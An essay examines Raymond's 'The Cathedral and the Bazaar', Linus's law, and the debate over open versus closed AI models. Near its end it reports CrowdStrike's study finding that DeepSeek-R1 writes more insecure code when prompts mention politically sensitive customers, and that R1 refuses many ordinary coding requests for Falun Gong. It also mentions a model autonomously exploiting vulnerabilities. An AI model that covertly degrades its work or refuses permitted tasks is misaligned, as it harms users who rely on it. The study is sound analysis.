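# Raymond's "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" and the debate over open and closed AI

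## What did Raymond's essay claim, and has it held up for software?

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the American programmer Eric S. Raymond argued that software improves faster when anyone can read, test and change it than when a small group builds it in private. He first presented the essay at a Linux conference in May 1997 and revised it until 2000. It helped persuade Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, to publish its browser's code in 1998. People have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence, using it against companies that keep their models to themselves.

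The comparison needs a few terms. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, which programmers read and edit. A company can keep this text secret and hand over only a version for machines to run; an open-source project publishes the text and lets anyone reuse it. An AI model also has some source code, but what the model does depends mostly on its weights: numbers, often billions or more, that training sets. No programmer writes them. A closed model is one that users reach only through its owner's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its training code and training data as well. (Which of these deserves the name "open-source AI" is a matter of dispute.)

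### Two ways of building software

Raymond wrote the essay because Linux had surprised him. Linus Torvalds began the operating system in Helsinki in 1991, and several thousand programmers around the world then built it with him over the Internet, mostly in their spare time. When Raymond came across it in early 1993, he had worked on open-source programs for ten years and had always thought that software above a certain complexity needed central planning. He believed that a few experts had to build an operating system as one builds a cathedral, and show nobody the work before it was ready. Torvalds instead accepted contributions from anyone, delegated whatever he could, and published new versions constantly, early on sometimes more than once a day. To Raymond this looked like a bazaar, and he could not at first see why it worked.

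Raymond's cathedral and bazaar differ in who does the work and how soon other people see it. The code can be public in both. One of his main examples of cathedral style is GNU Emacs, a text editor from the Free Software Foundation, whose code anyone may copy and change. A small group wrote the core of Emacs and left long intervals between releases. Users wrote an equally free library of extensions around that core, traded them through public archives and often rewrote them three or four times before they became stable. A bazaar therefore needs more than a licence that lets everyone copy a product. Somebody also has to show unfinished work and take in other people's changes.

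Raymond then tried the method himself. In June 1996 he took over popclient, a small program that fetched e-mail from a server, and ran it as Torvalds ran Linux. He released a new version at least every ten days or so, added everyone who wrote to him about the program to a list of testers, which peaked at close to 300, and asked those testers about design decisions. Users sent good bug reports from the start, often with fixes attached. The best idea in the program also came from a user, Harry Hochheiser, who sent in code that passed fetched mail to the mail software already on the user's machine. Raymond threw out a good part of the old design to make room for it, and he renamed the program fetchmail.

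This was a weak test of the theory. Raymond had no cathedral-style project to compare it with, and he judged the result himself. He also describes himself as an energetic extrovert who enjoys working a crowd, and his personality may have contributed as much to the result as the method did.

### Linus's law

The essay's central claim is about debugging, the work of finding and fixing errors. Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named this Linus's law, after Torvalds. His fuller version is that, with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem and someone will find the fix obvious.

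Raymond reasons that a serious error in a large program often produces different symptoms, depending on the machine and on what the user was doing. Each symptom can be traced back to the faulty line by a different path, and nobody can tell in advance which paths are easy. An expert who tries them one after another is as likely to start with a hard path as with an easy one. If a hundred people try different paths at once, one of them will probably find an easy one, even if most of them are less skilled than the expert. They hardly need to coordinate, and they learn from frequent releases when they can stop.

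Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of tracing a certain fault in a given week. With 100 testers, the chance that at least one succeeds that week is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300, it is about 95%. But this calculation assumes the testers are independent. If they all overlook the same thing, adding more of them doesn't help. Raymond recognized this, and attributed the benefit to the variety of people as much as to their number. In 2014, answering readers' questions for *Interviews*, a feature of the technology news site Slashdot, he said that a handful of reviewers who think very differently may do better than a large number with the same blind spots.

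Raymond's first version of the law was that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and added that finding it is the bigger challenge.

This division of labour works only if the finder can tell the fixer something useful, which is much easier with access to the source code. In a section he added in 2000, Raymond compared two sorts of bug report. Users who cannot see the code report symptoms and tend to leave out the circumstances that matter, and the developer may be unable to reproduce the failure. Users who can see the code may report that a variable overflows under certain conditions, or that a particular line mishandles a boundary case, and a quick look at the code is often enough. One such report can clear up half a dozen symptoms that nobody had connected.

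### The objection from Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system in the 1960s, had given a well-known reason to expect all this to fail. He argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The work people do grows in proportion to their number, but the communication between them grows faster. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 people who all talk to one another have 4,950 channels to maintain.

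Raymond's answer was that open-source projects typically have a core of one to three developers and many outsiders, often hundreds, who send in reports and changes but have little to do with each other. If a project has 3 core developers and 97 outsiders who each talk to one core member, there are 3 channels within the core and 97 to the outsiders, or 100 in total. If all 100 people talked to each other, there would be 4,950.

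The saving is real, but all 97 outside channels end at three people, about 32 each, who have to judge whatever arrives. A project like this can have any number of people examining its code and still have very few who can act on what they find.

### What a bazaar needs

Raymond thought the method had limits, and wrote that nobody can start a project from nothing in bazaar style. Volunteers need a program that runs, however badly, and a reason to believe it will become good. Torvalds started with code and ideas from Minix, a small teaching system, and took his design from Unix. Raymond started with popclient. Netscape ran into this limit. For more than a year after the company published its browser's code, outsiders could not build the browser without a licence for a third party's proprietary library, and volunteers never came in large numbers. The project had no production-quality browser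 for two and a half years.

However, a core that a few people built in cathedral style can support add-ons developed in bazaar style. Emacs worked this way, and in 2000 Raymond added the example of MATLAB, a commercial data analysis program whose users write tools on top of a core they don't control. He reported that users of such products find that most of the innovation happens in the open part.

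Raymond also wrote in 1999 that, in a world of cheap PCs and fast Internet links, the only really limiting resource is "skilled attention". Open-source projects die when their developers lose interest, and almost never for lack of machines. That was clearly right for a mail program. But his claim is about what programming requires, and it doesn't apply to products that take a warehouse of computers to make.

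### Early criticism and the first numbers

Nikolai Bezroukov, who supported open source but thought poorly of the essay, attacked most of this in 1999. He denied that the Internet had made Brooks's law inapplicable. Linux only seemed exempt, he argued, because Unix had already settled the design, so strangers could divide up the remaining work without much discussion. He also didn't think Linux was a bazaar at its centre, since Torvalds had the last word on every change to the kernel, the core of the system, and trusted lieutenants screened what reached him. Finally, he objected to treating all bugs alike. In his view, many readers may catch a simple slip in the code, but errors of logic are perhaps ten times harder to find, and flaws in the architecture are worse. He added that talented programmers would rather write their own code than look for bugs in other people's.

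Raymond had largely granted the point about design. He too thought a bazaar needs a working start, and his model of a small core of developers with a halo of contributors leaves plenty of room for a leader like Torvalds to reject changes. To the charge that bazaars can only copy, he replied that new ideas come from individuals under any system, and that an open project lets someone with a good idea gather helpers without first having to persuade their superiors. His answer on the kinds of bugs was weaker, and later evidence on that point mostly supports Bezroukov.

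Early bug counts favored Linux. Delio (2004) reported that in a four-year analysis, five Stanford researchers counted 985 bugs in the kernel's 5.7 million lines of code. That is about 0.17 per thousand lines, well below the average for commercial software. An open project can evidently produce clean code, but the count doesn't show that the number of readers was the reason, since a good core team would have the same effect.

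### Counting the developers

In *Secure open source collaboration* (2009), software engineering researchers Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams studied the Linux kernel in a commercial Red Hat release. They used change logs to count how many developers had changed each file, then compared the counts with known security flaws, or vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

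Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives updated figures. Over about 16 months before the release, 557 developers changed 10,454 files, 284 of which turned out to be vulnerable. The share of vulnerable files was 44.4% among files with nine or more developers and 2.9% among the rest. *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law and software security* (Meneely and Williams, 2010) extended the analysis to the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

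A defender of the law has several good answers:

- The studies counted people who changed a file, while Raymond was also talking about people who use, read and test it. Meneely acknowledged the difference.
- Files with many developers also change a lot. In the kernel, vulnerable files had 14.2 changes on average and the others 4.0, and every change is a chance to make a mistake.
- Only known flaws enter the count, so a busy file may look worse because more people examined it.
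- The files with nine or more developers accounted for just 9.5% of the vulnerable ones.

One finding even supports Raymond. Files that otherwise separate groups had worked on were more often vulnerable, and Meneely took this to mean that the groups would have done better to work together and pool their perspectives.

A later study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, is harder to explain away because it counted reviewers. In *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues (2014) examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Developers may send their riskiest files to more people. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers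 had taken part in reviews of earlier security fixes. These results fit what Raymond wrote about skilled attention better than they fit his slogan.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. Attackers could use it to read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* said it affected about 18% of encrypted websites. The flaw had been in the public code for more than two years. Anyone could have read that code, but few people had the job of doing so. John Walsh estimated that OpenSSL had the equivalent of two full-time developers for 500,000 lines of code, according to *Free Can Make You Bleed*, posted on Slashdot by jones_supa.

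Robin Seggelmann, the developer who had made the mistake, said that a reviewer had missed it too and that the project needed more reviewers. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* points out that if every undiscovered bug proves there were too few eyes, nothing can count against the law. The article also reports a more damaging criticism from Theo de Raadt, founder of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. De Raadt said that a standard memory library already protected against this type of attack, but OpenSSL's developers had bypassed that protection to gain speed on some systems. People looking for slips in the code are unlikely to report an engineering decision like that as a bug.

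Defenders of open source had stronger arguments on other points. Once the news was out, open-source projects began patching within hours. In *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures*, Schneier (2014) cites the security expert Dan Geer's view that we would not know about Heartbleed if OpenSSL had been closed, though Geer adds that openness had proved "no talisman against error". Raymond had made a similar defence in the Slashdot interview a month earlier. He said that critics count the bugs they can see and forget the ones they can't see in closed programs, and that he had recently learned alarming things about the software inside home routers. This is a fair warning against judging open source by its scandals, but it does not show that closed code is generally worse, because outsiders cannot count the bugs in closed programs.

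The xz backdoor of 2024 was planted deliberately. xz is a small compression tool included in most Linux systems, and one volunteer had maintained it for years. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful changes, became a co-maintainer, and then hid code in two releases that would have given the attacker a way into certain servers. Raymond had observed that open-source contributors select themselves, and thought that anyone who took the trouble to contribute was very likely to have something useful to offer, but an attacker can take that trouble too. Part of the malicious code was also only in the packaged releases, not in the public repository where people would normally read the source.

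Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Believers in the law can cite this as support, since an outsider with his own reasons for looking traced a symptom into the code and raised the alarm before the bad versions reached the stable releases of the major Linux distributions. Sceptics will say that everyone was lucky. Both seem right. Freund could trace the delay because the code was open, but openness didn't ensure that anyone would investigate such a small delay.

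### Old bugs and a new kind of reader

In 2026 AI models began to find flaws that people had missed for decades. Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of them within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering. The oldest had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* also lists a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, open-source software that many programs use to handle video.

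So a bug can go unnoticed in public code for a generation, even in a project whose members pride themselves on security. Raymond's defenders can reply that the major operating systems include closed ones, so the finding is no argument for secrecy. They can add that he never said how many eyeballs would be enough. He wrote that each new tester raises the chance that somebody's tools will suit the problem, and the model was a tester with very different tools. This reply preserves the law but somewhat weakens the case for bazaars, because one company's model found the bug after the volunteers that open code attracts had missed it.

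Torvalds's remark that finding flaws is the bigger challenge may also need revising. SecureWorld reported that thousands of the model's findings were still under coordinated disclosure, the practice of keeping a flaw quiet while the software's maintainers prepare a fix. When a machine can find thousands of flaws, progress is limited by how quickly people can understand and repair them, and in many open-source projects two or three core developers still do that work.

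## Who has applied the essay to AI, and what do they claim?

Few advocates of open AI mention Raymond. Many more argue from Linux or from open-source software in general, and some say only that a system is safer when outsiders can examine it. The difference matters because Linux may have succeeded for reasons other than the ones Raymond gave. Advocates also make three separate claims: that open models will match or displace closed ones, that they will be safer, and that they will spread power. One of these could be true without the others. For example, open models could displace closed ones without spreading power if only a few companies could afford to run them.

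### Writers who name the essay

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) cites Raymond to support the view that open collaboration has let researchers and companies build on shared infrastructure. Its thesis, however, is that openness is not enough for AI. It also calls for "public AI", meaning infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible and govern them in the public interest. Raymond, who thought skilled attention was the only scarce resource, saw no such need for software.

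Other writers borrow the essay's images. Blaze Media describes power moving from "the hushed cathedral of proprietary knowledge" to a noisy bazaar as developers post their models online. Here "cathedral" means secrecy, but Raymond's own example of a cathedral, Emacs, had public code. A company that trains a model in private and then posts the finished weights is also building in cathedral style. In *The Cathedral, the Bazaar and the Kitchen*, vrypan (2026) applies the essay to small personal programs, whose owners share ideas like recipes, and not to AI models.

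An article excerpted in Briefly's *How much will openness matter to AI?* rejects Linus's law as an explanation for open source's success. It argues that open source wins where every company needs a technology but none hopes to gain an edge over its rivals from it, and that Linux won the server market because operating systems had become a commodity. If that is right, Linux is a poor guide to AI while companies are competing hard to have the best model.

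### The "Linux moment", the Google memo and e/acc

The comparison with Linux is older than the current dispute. In January 2023, the computer scientist Chris Ré (2023) wrote in *AI's Linux Moment* that AI might be entering an age of major open-source efforts that build substantial and long-lasting models. He noted that AI researchers had shared code for years, but he meant products that many people would keep using, as they do Linux.

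A blunter version appeared that May in a leaked Google memo by an unnamed engineer, "We Have No Moat... And Neither Does OpenAI". (A moat is a business advantage that competitors cannot easily copy.) Meta had recently released Llama, a language model, and outsiders had quickly produced many specialised versions of it. The engineer wrote that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch". According to Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, the engineer's advice was to stop focusing on the next giant model and work with the open-source community.

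The outsiders the memo praised had mostly adapted a model that Meta had paid to train, which looks more like users writing extensions for Emacs than strangers building Linux. The memo's forecast about who would win was half right. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four top-scoring models on one widely used index were still closed in September 2026, and the next four were open.

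Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came to favor open AI for different reasons. Guillaume Verdon launched this online movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, and its main opponents are people who want to slow AI down for safety. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes Verdon's view that "acceleration is the only option". It also quotes a co-founder, known as Bayeslord, who supported work on making AI reliable but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The investor Marc Andreessen, who adopted the e/acc label, applied this outlook to open models in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He argued that even where open-source AI failed to beat the companies, it would make the technology available to people whatever their means.

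Like Raymond, Andreessen trusts many independent builders over a few planners, but he doesn't cite Raymond, and he is mainly concerned with who gets to use AI. His case is closer to that of the open-source programmers of the late 1990s who, according to The New Atlantis, insisted that nobody should restrict how people used their code or hold the programmers liable for it.

The word "Cathedral" can cause confusion because some people in the same online circles use it as a term of abuse unrelated to Raymond's metaphor. That sense comes from the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug and applied it to universities and the press acting together as an unelected power. The New Atlantis treats Moldbug's readers and e/acc as different factions of the technology world.

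### DeepSeek-R1

RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) dates the real race between open and closed models from Christmas 2024, when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released the weights of an impressive model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before answering. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 and, according to DeepSeek, cost far less to develop. On 27 January the share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, fell sharply.

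DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. It also published a paper describing how it trained R1, but it withheld the training data, according to *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025). By February, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, was trying to recreate the missing data and training code. R1 was therefore open-weight but not fully open. Its licence was still a real change from the custom terms that Meta attached to Llama. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called R1 "a major reset", as quoted by the ACLU of Oklahoma. He said that no clear frontier model since ChatGPT had come with open weights and no restrictions on what people built from it.

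DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had explained the policy in a July 2024 interview with a publication of the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary moat when a technology is changing fast, and that the company's lasting advantage was its team. He said the company lost little by publishing, and that doing so earned respect and helped attract talented people. Raymond also thought that programmers work for reputation, so the two arguments partly overlap. But Liang did not say that he needed outside developers to improve the model.

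In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, outside analysts Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) suggest less high-minded motives for Chinese companies in general, including geopolitical prestige and a wish to undermine the revenue of American laboratories. Companies could have either motive even if Raymond were wrong about how to build software.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known reading of R1. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Shaastra's *The open-source edge in AI* (2025), he wrote that the correct reading was "Open-source models are surpassing proprietary ones", and that people who thought China was overtaking the United States were wrong. This conclusion suited Meta, which had spent two years promoting its own downloadable models. It also went beyond the evidence, since one strong model with open weights doesn't show that openness made it strong.

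In *DeepSeek Proves It*, Jim Zemlin (2025), who heads the Linux Foundation, argued that DeepSeek's R1 model contained no great algorithmic breakthrough. He said its engineers had combined known techniques in new ways, then used R1's output to improve smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families, which they also released. Zemlin compared this with Docker, a 2013 tool for packaging programs, which rearranged existing parts of Linux and changed how companies run software. He concluded that it would take "thousands of eyes on the problem" to make intelligence nearly free.

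That phrase echoes Linus's law, though Zemlin does not name Raymond. In Raymond's law, people look for the cause of a bug, and anyone who finds it has helped. Zemlin wants people to find better ways of making AI. But his own example falls short of a bazaar, because it is a small team that took a fresh look at a problem and then published its methods, as scientists have long done.

Zemlin's second piece, a day later, had a better example. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face produced an open version within a day, and five other open competitors appeared. Zemlin admitted that Hugging Face's version was not yet comparable, but took the speed as proof that open source wins "Always". But these tools are largely ordinary programs that control when a model searches and what it does next. Programmers can copy and edit them like any other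 source code, so the example provides little evidence about the models underneath.

Matt Asay, a technology executive who had worked for the company behind Ubuntu Linux, made the comparison explicit in *InfoWorld*, writing "It's Linux all over again." According to extracts in Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'*, Asay thought that tens of thousands of developers were improving and extending open models in ways that no central organisation could manage. He pointed to OpenSeek, a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence project meant to surpass DeepSeek with help from developers around the world. He also argued that DeepSeek "stopped being Chinese the minute it was released on Hugging Face", and that no government could contain it.

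Some Slashdot readers disagreed. One replied that weights, a description and a paper don't make a model open source, and that the model would stop being Chinese only when somebody trained another without its political slant. The same reader wanted models that outsiders could reproduce. Another pointed out that the leading models were too large for hobbyists, which made it hard for a loose group to work on them. Asay's supporters answered that DeepSeek had published its methods and later many of its tools, and that people could retrain the model to remove the slant. They conceded that building one from scratch would still cost millions of euros, which few outsiders could afford.

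### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The argument moved to Washington in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that K3 had approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. American companies were already switching to cheaper Chinese models, and the Trump administration was considering action against the Chinese models, including sanctions on laboratories accused of copying American work through distillation.

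Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, together with a technical report and three of its tools for training models. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) described the licence as a modified MIT licence. The American industry had already responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The first published version had 25 signatories (NVIDIA, 2026). By 3 August there were more than 270 (Microsoft, 2026).

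The signatories begin with software. In the 1980s, they write, open-source pioneers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code, and the results now support most of the Internet. The United States "now faces a similar choice" with AI. They never mention Raymond or his essay, and they make all three claims:

- **Winning.** They say that America will lead in AI by getting it into every factory, hospital and classroom, more than by having the single best model. They expect organisations to run cheap specialised models for most tasks and keep the most capable ones for the hardest problems. This is a more modest claim than LeCun's, because it leaves room for closed models at the top.
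- **Safety.** Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Just as open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, the signatories argue, AI safety may depend on letting more people test models. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.
- **Power.** They say that open weights prevent a few providers from controlling a critical technology, and let customers keep their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

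The safety claim is the closest to Raymond's argument, but it also assumes the most, because examining a model has to be enough like reading source code for his lesson to apply. Some advocates go further and don't rely on the history of Linux at all. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries draws on cryptography instead, arguing that the best encryption algorithms are public because more mathematicians can then study them. But mathematicians can read an algorithm that a person wrote, and K3's weights were produced by training rather than written by anyone.

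Many of the signatories also stood to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them on. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, while Meta and the French company Mistral have released open models of their own. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* concluded that a company's business model helps predict its position. Google and OpenAI are exceptions, since they sell mostly closed models but signed over the weekend after the letter appeared. Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

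### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in reply on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether anyone published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret.

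He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might well be riskier in this respect, because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he said that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

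Amodei accepted much of the signatories' argument about power, agreeing that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for some uses at least, strengthen competition. But he rejected their safety claim as stated. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, especially in biology, and he wanted tests before release to settle the question.

The two sides were therefore closer than they appeared in the headlines. Both wanted targeted rules against illicit distillation, and neither wanted a ban. But they disagreed over who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories wanted restrictions to follow "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, because a harm found afterwards might be impossible to undo. Compulsory tests could well prevent the release of a particular open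 model. Like the letter, Amodei's proposals would also serve a commercial interest, because limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of his company's cheapest competitors.

A different objection came from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI. In a post quoted by Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". *Open-source communism* summarises the reasoning: if free models become as good as the leading laboratories' own, the laboratories lose revenue, raise less money and make slower progress. Ball has an obvious interest too, though Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models. His argument is a problem for e/acc, which wants AI development to be both fast and open. *Open-source communism* replies that software has historically not behaved like an ordinary market. That was true of programs volunteers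 could write at home, but it is less reassuring about products that need a large investment before anyone can share them.

### Whose freedom?

By September Washington had debated a ban and declined it, according to Mozilla, which had signed the letter. The history of open source still gives a reason to doubt that open models will spread power. The movement began as "free software", with the political goal of giving freedom to the person using the computer. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, Shreeharsh Kelkar (2026) argues that it failed at this and freed developers instead. He thinks that people can share code for different ends and that these ends changed as the world around the movement changed, and he doesn't call the result a betrayal. He was responding to a colleague, Ben Recht, who wants researchers to build a community around open models, with its own people, data and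 computing power. Kelkar warns that people who agree on open weights today may find that they wanted them for different reasons.

Even Idah, an admirer of Linux who used to work at the Linux company Red Hat, supplies evidence for this. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, Idah writes that the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which no longer had to rent an operating system on somebody else's terms. Idah also sees a wider benefit, because free software let millions of smaller businesses try things before they had much revenue. Linux thus helped many people build businesses, including some that now hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

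K3 may spread power even less widely. Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote an estimate that the equipment needed to run it well costs $4 million to $6 million per rack (a cabinet of processors). Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company. They can choose among hosts, which limits what any one host can charge or forbid, but they won't be as independent as someone who runs Linux on an old PC.

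Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says that supporters of open AI are trading on a reputation that open-source software earned. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute (2026), she grants that it is useful to reuse a model or run it privately. But she calls the larger promise of open AI "narrative arbitrage", because the virtues of open-source software "do not cleanly map on to AI".

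Tim O'Reilly, whose company published Raymond's essay as a book, has a friendlier version of this doubt. He noticed years ago that OpenOffice, a free office suite built as one large block, never attracted much of a community. In *Why Open Source Matters for AI*, he concludes that a licence is not enough, and that people also need a small core with standard connections so they can add to it without asking permission. According to Tamari's notes, *Tim O'Reilly keynote* (2026), O'Reilly said at a conference on 2 December 2026 that we don't yet know what the "unit of sharing" is for AI. For Linux, the unit was a change to the source code, which a stranger could write, explain and send to Torvalds.

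## Do many eyes find and fix the faults in a model?

Someone who reports a fault in Linux can name the lines of code that cause it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that anyone can do the same for a model. In a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he said that open source lets people read the source code, but "here we can't see inside the model." He added that the usual benefit of open source, that many people's work adds up, doesn't carry over in quite the same way. He called openness a red herring and said he only asks whether a new model is good. This view suits Amodei, whose company sells a closed model, but it is also a serious objection to Linus's law.

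The bug reports Raymond valued most point to a particular line of code, which the maintainer can correct. If a user reports that a model gave the wrong date for a treaty, the developer can reproduce the error but has no such line to correct. The model consists of billions of numbers, and the ones that produced the wrong date also help produce many other answers.

A crowd can find symptoms of faults in a model at least as well as in a program, since anyone can talk to a model. But under Linus's law, someone must then trace the symptom to its cause before the fix becomes obvious, and that step is missing when the fault lies in the model's weights, though not all faults do.

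### The code around the weights

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that a small program called the tokenizer turns into numbers. A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. People write both the tokenizer and the template, and can read them.

After Microsoft released Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, users complained of strange output. In *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*, Daniel and Michael Han (2025), brothers who maintain the open-source fine-tuning tool Unsloth, reported four bugs. Phi-4's tokenizer settings named the wrong marker for the end of a reply, so stray markers appeared in the text. The same marker also served as padding, the filler that makes training examples equally long. Training ignores padding, so a fine-tuned version of Phi-4 might never learn to end its replies. The chat template also opened a new reply even when the surrounding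 software had not requested one.

Linus's law works well here. Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen the stray markers in his own experiments and recognised the explanation when the Hans published it. The Hans say their version matched or beat Microsoft's on a public leaderboard, but they had also rearranged the model into another format, so the scores don't show the effect of the fixes alone. Their earlier corrections to Google's Gemma spread more widely. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* explains that one of the bugs made the model's calculation of word positions less precise. The repair went into Transformers, a shared library for running models, and everyone who upgraded the library received it. Unsloth still does this work, and its 2026 release notes for *v0.1.48 beta* list an improved chat template for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

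The Hans needed the weights to run the model and see the symptoms. But the mistakes were in human-readable files, and the brothers could fix them without retraining the model.

### A published training method

GRPO is the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1 to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a checking program typically scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model, token by token, to make answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that the published formula divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length.

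Suppose a wrong answer carries a total penalty of 1, spread evenly over its tokens. Each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer and 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly, and the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong. When it is right, training favors short answers, because they earn more reward per token.

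The formula's second flaw is that it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This division doubles the adjustment if four of eight answers are right and roughly triples it if only one is. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get extra weight for no good reason.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero, whose answers grew longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argued that the formula's length bias might account for some of the growth. They removed both divisions and trained a small model with each of the original and corrected formulas. With the original, answers kept getting longer even as improvement in the scores slowed. The corrected formula limited the length of answers and made wrong ones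 much shorter, without hurting accuracy.

Raymond could cite this case in support of his argument. Outsiders read a published method, found a mistake and posted a repair that takes a few lines of code. Others soon used it. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers repeated an experiment with the corrected formula to check that the bias had not produced their result. By October, *λ-GRPO* (2025) had argued that the repair only partly removed the preference for length.

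However, Liu and colleagues also found a length bias in all five open-source training programs they examined. These programs implemented PPO, an older algorithm whose formula is sound, but their programmers had added a division by length. Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where every stretch of text has the same length and the division does no harm. The mistake was older than GRPO and had survived in popular public code, where it caused no crashes and its main effect looked like progress.

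The repair also couldn't fix R1 itself, because a corrected formula affects only future training runs, not the weights people have already downloaded.

### Faults in the weights

Other faults lie in the weights themselves. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) documents one in detail. The security company tested whether R1 writes worse code when a prompt mentions subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. It ran the full model directly, so that no filter in DeepSeek's app or online service could affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs, none of them relevant to the task. Five attempts at each combination made 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security. In a sample of 85 answers, it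 matched a human grader 91% of the time on whether code was vulnerable.

With no added description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same tests. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Each description had 250 prompts, so 68 answers were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. A few of the 121 descriptions would differ from the baseline by chance, but CrowdStrike found several statistically significant differences. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. In some of these cases, it planned the program in detail before refusing.

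CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggested that political training might have left the model with negative associations that affect the code it writes. With Heartbleed, by contrast, any competent C programmer could see the mistake once somebody had pointed it out.

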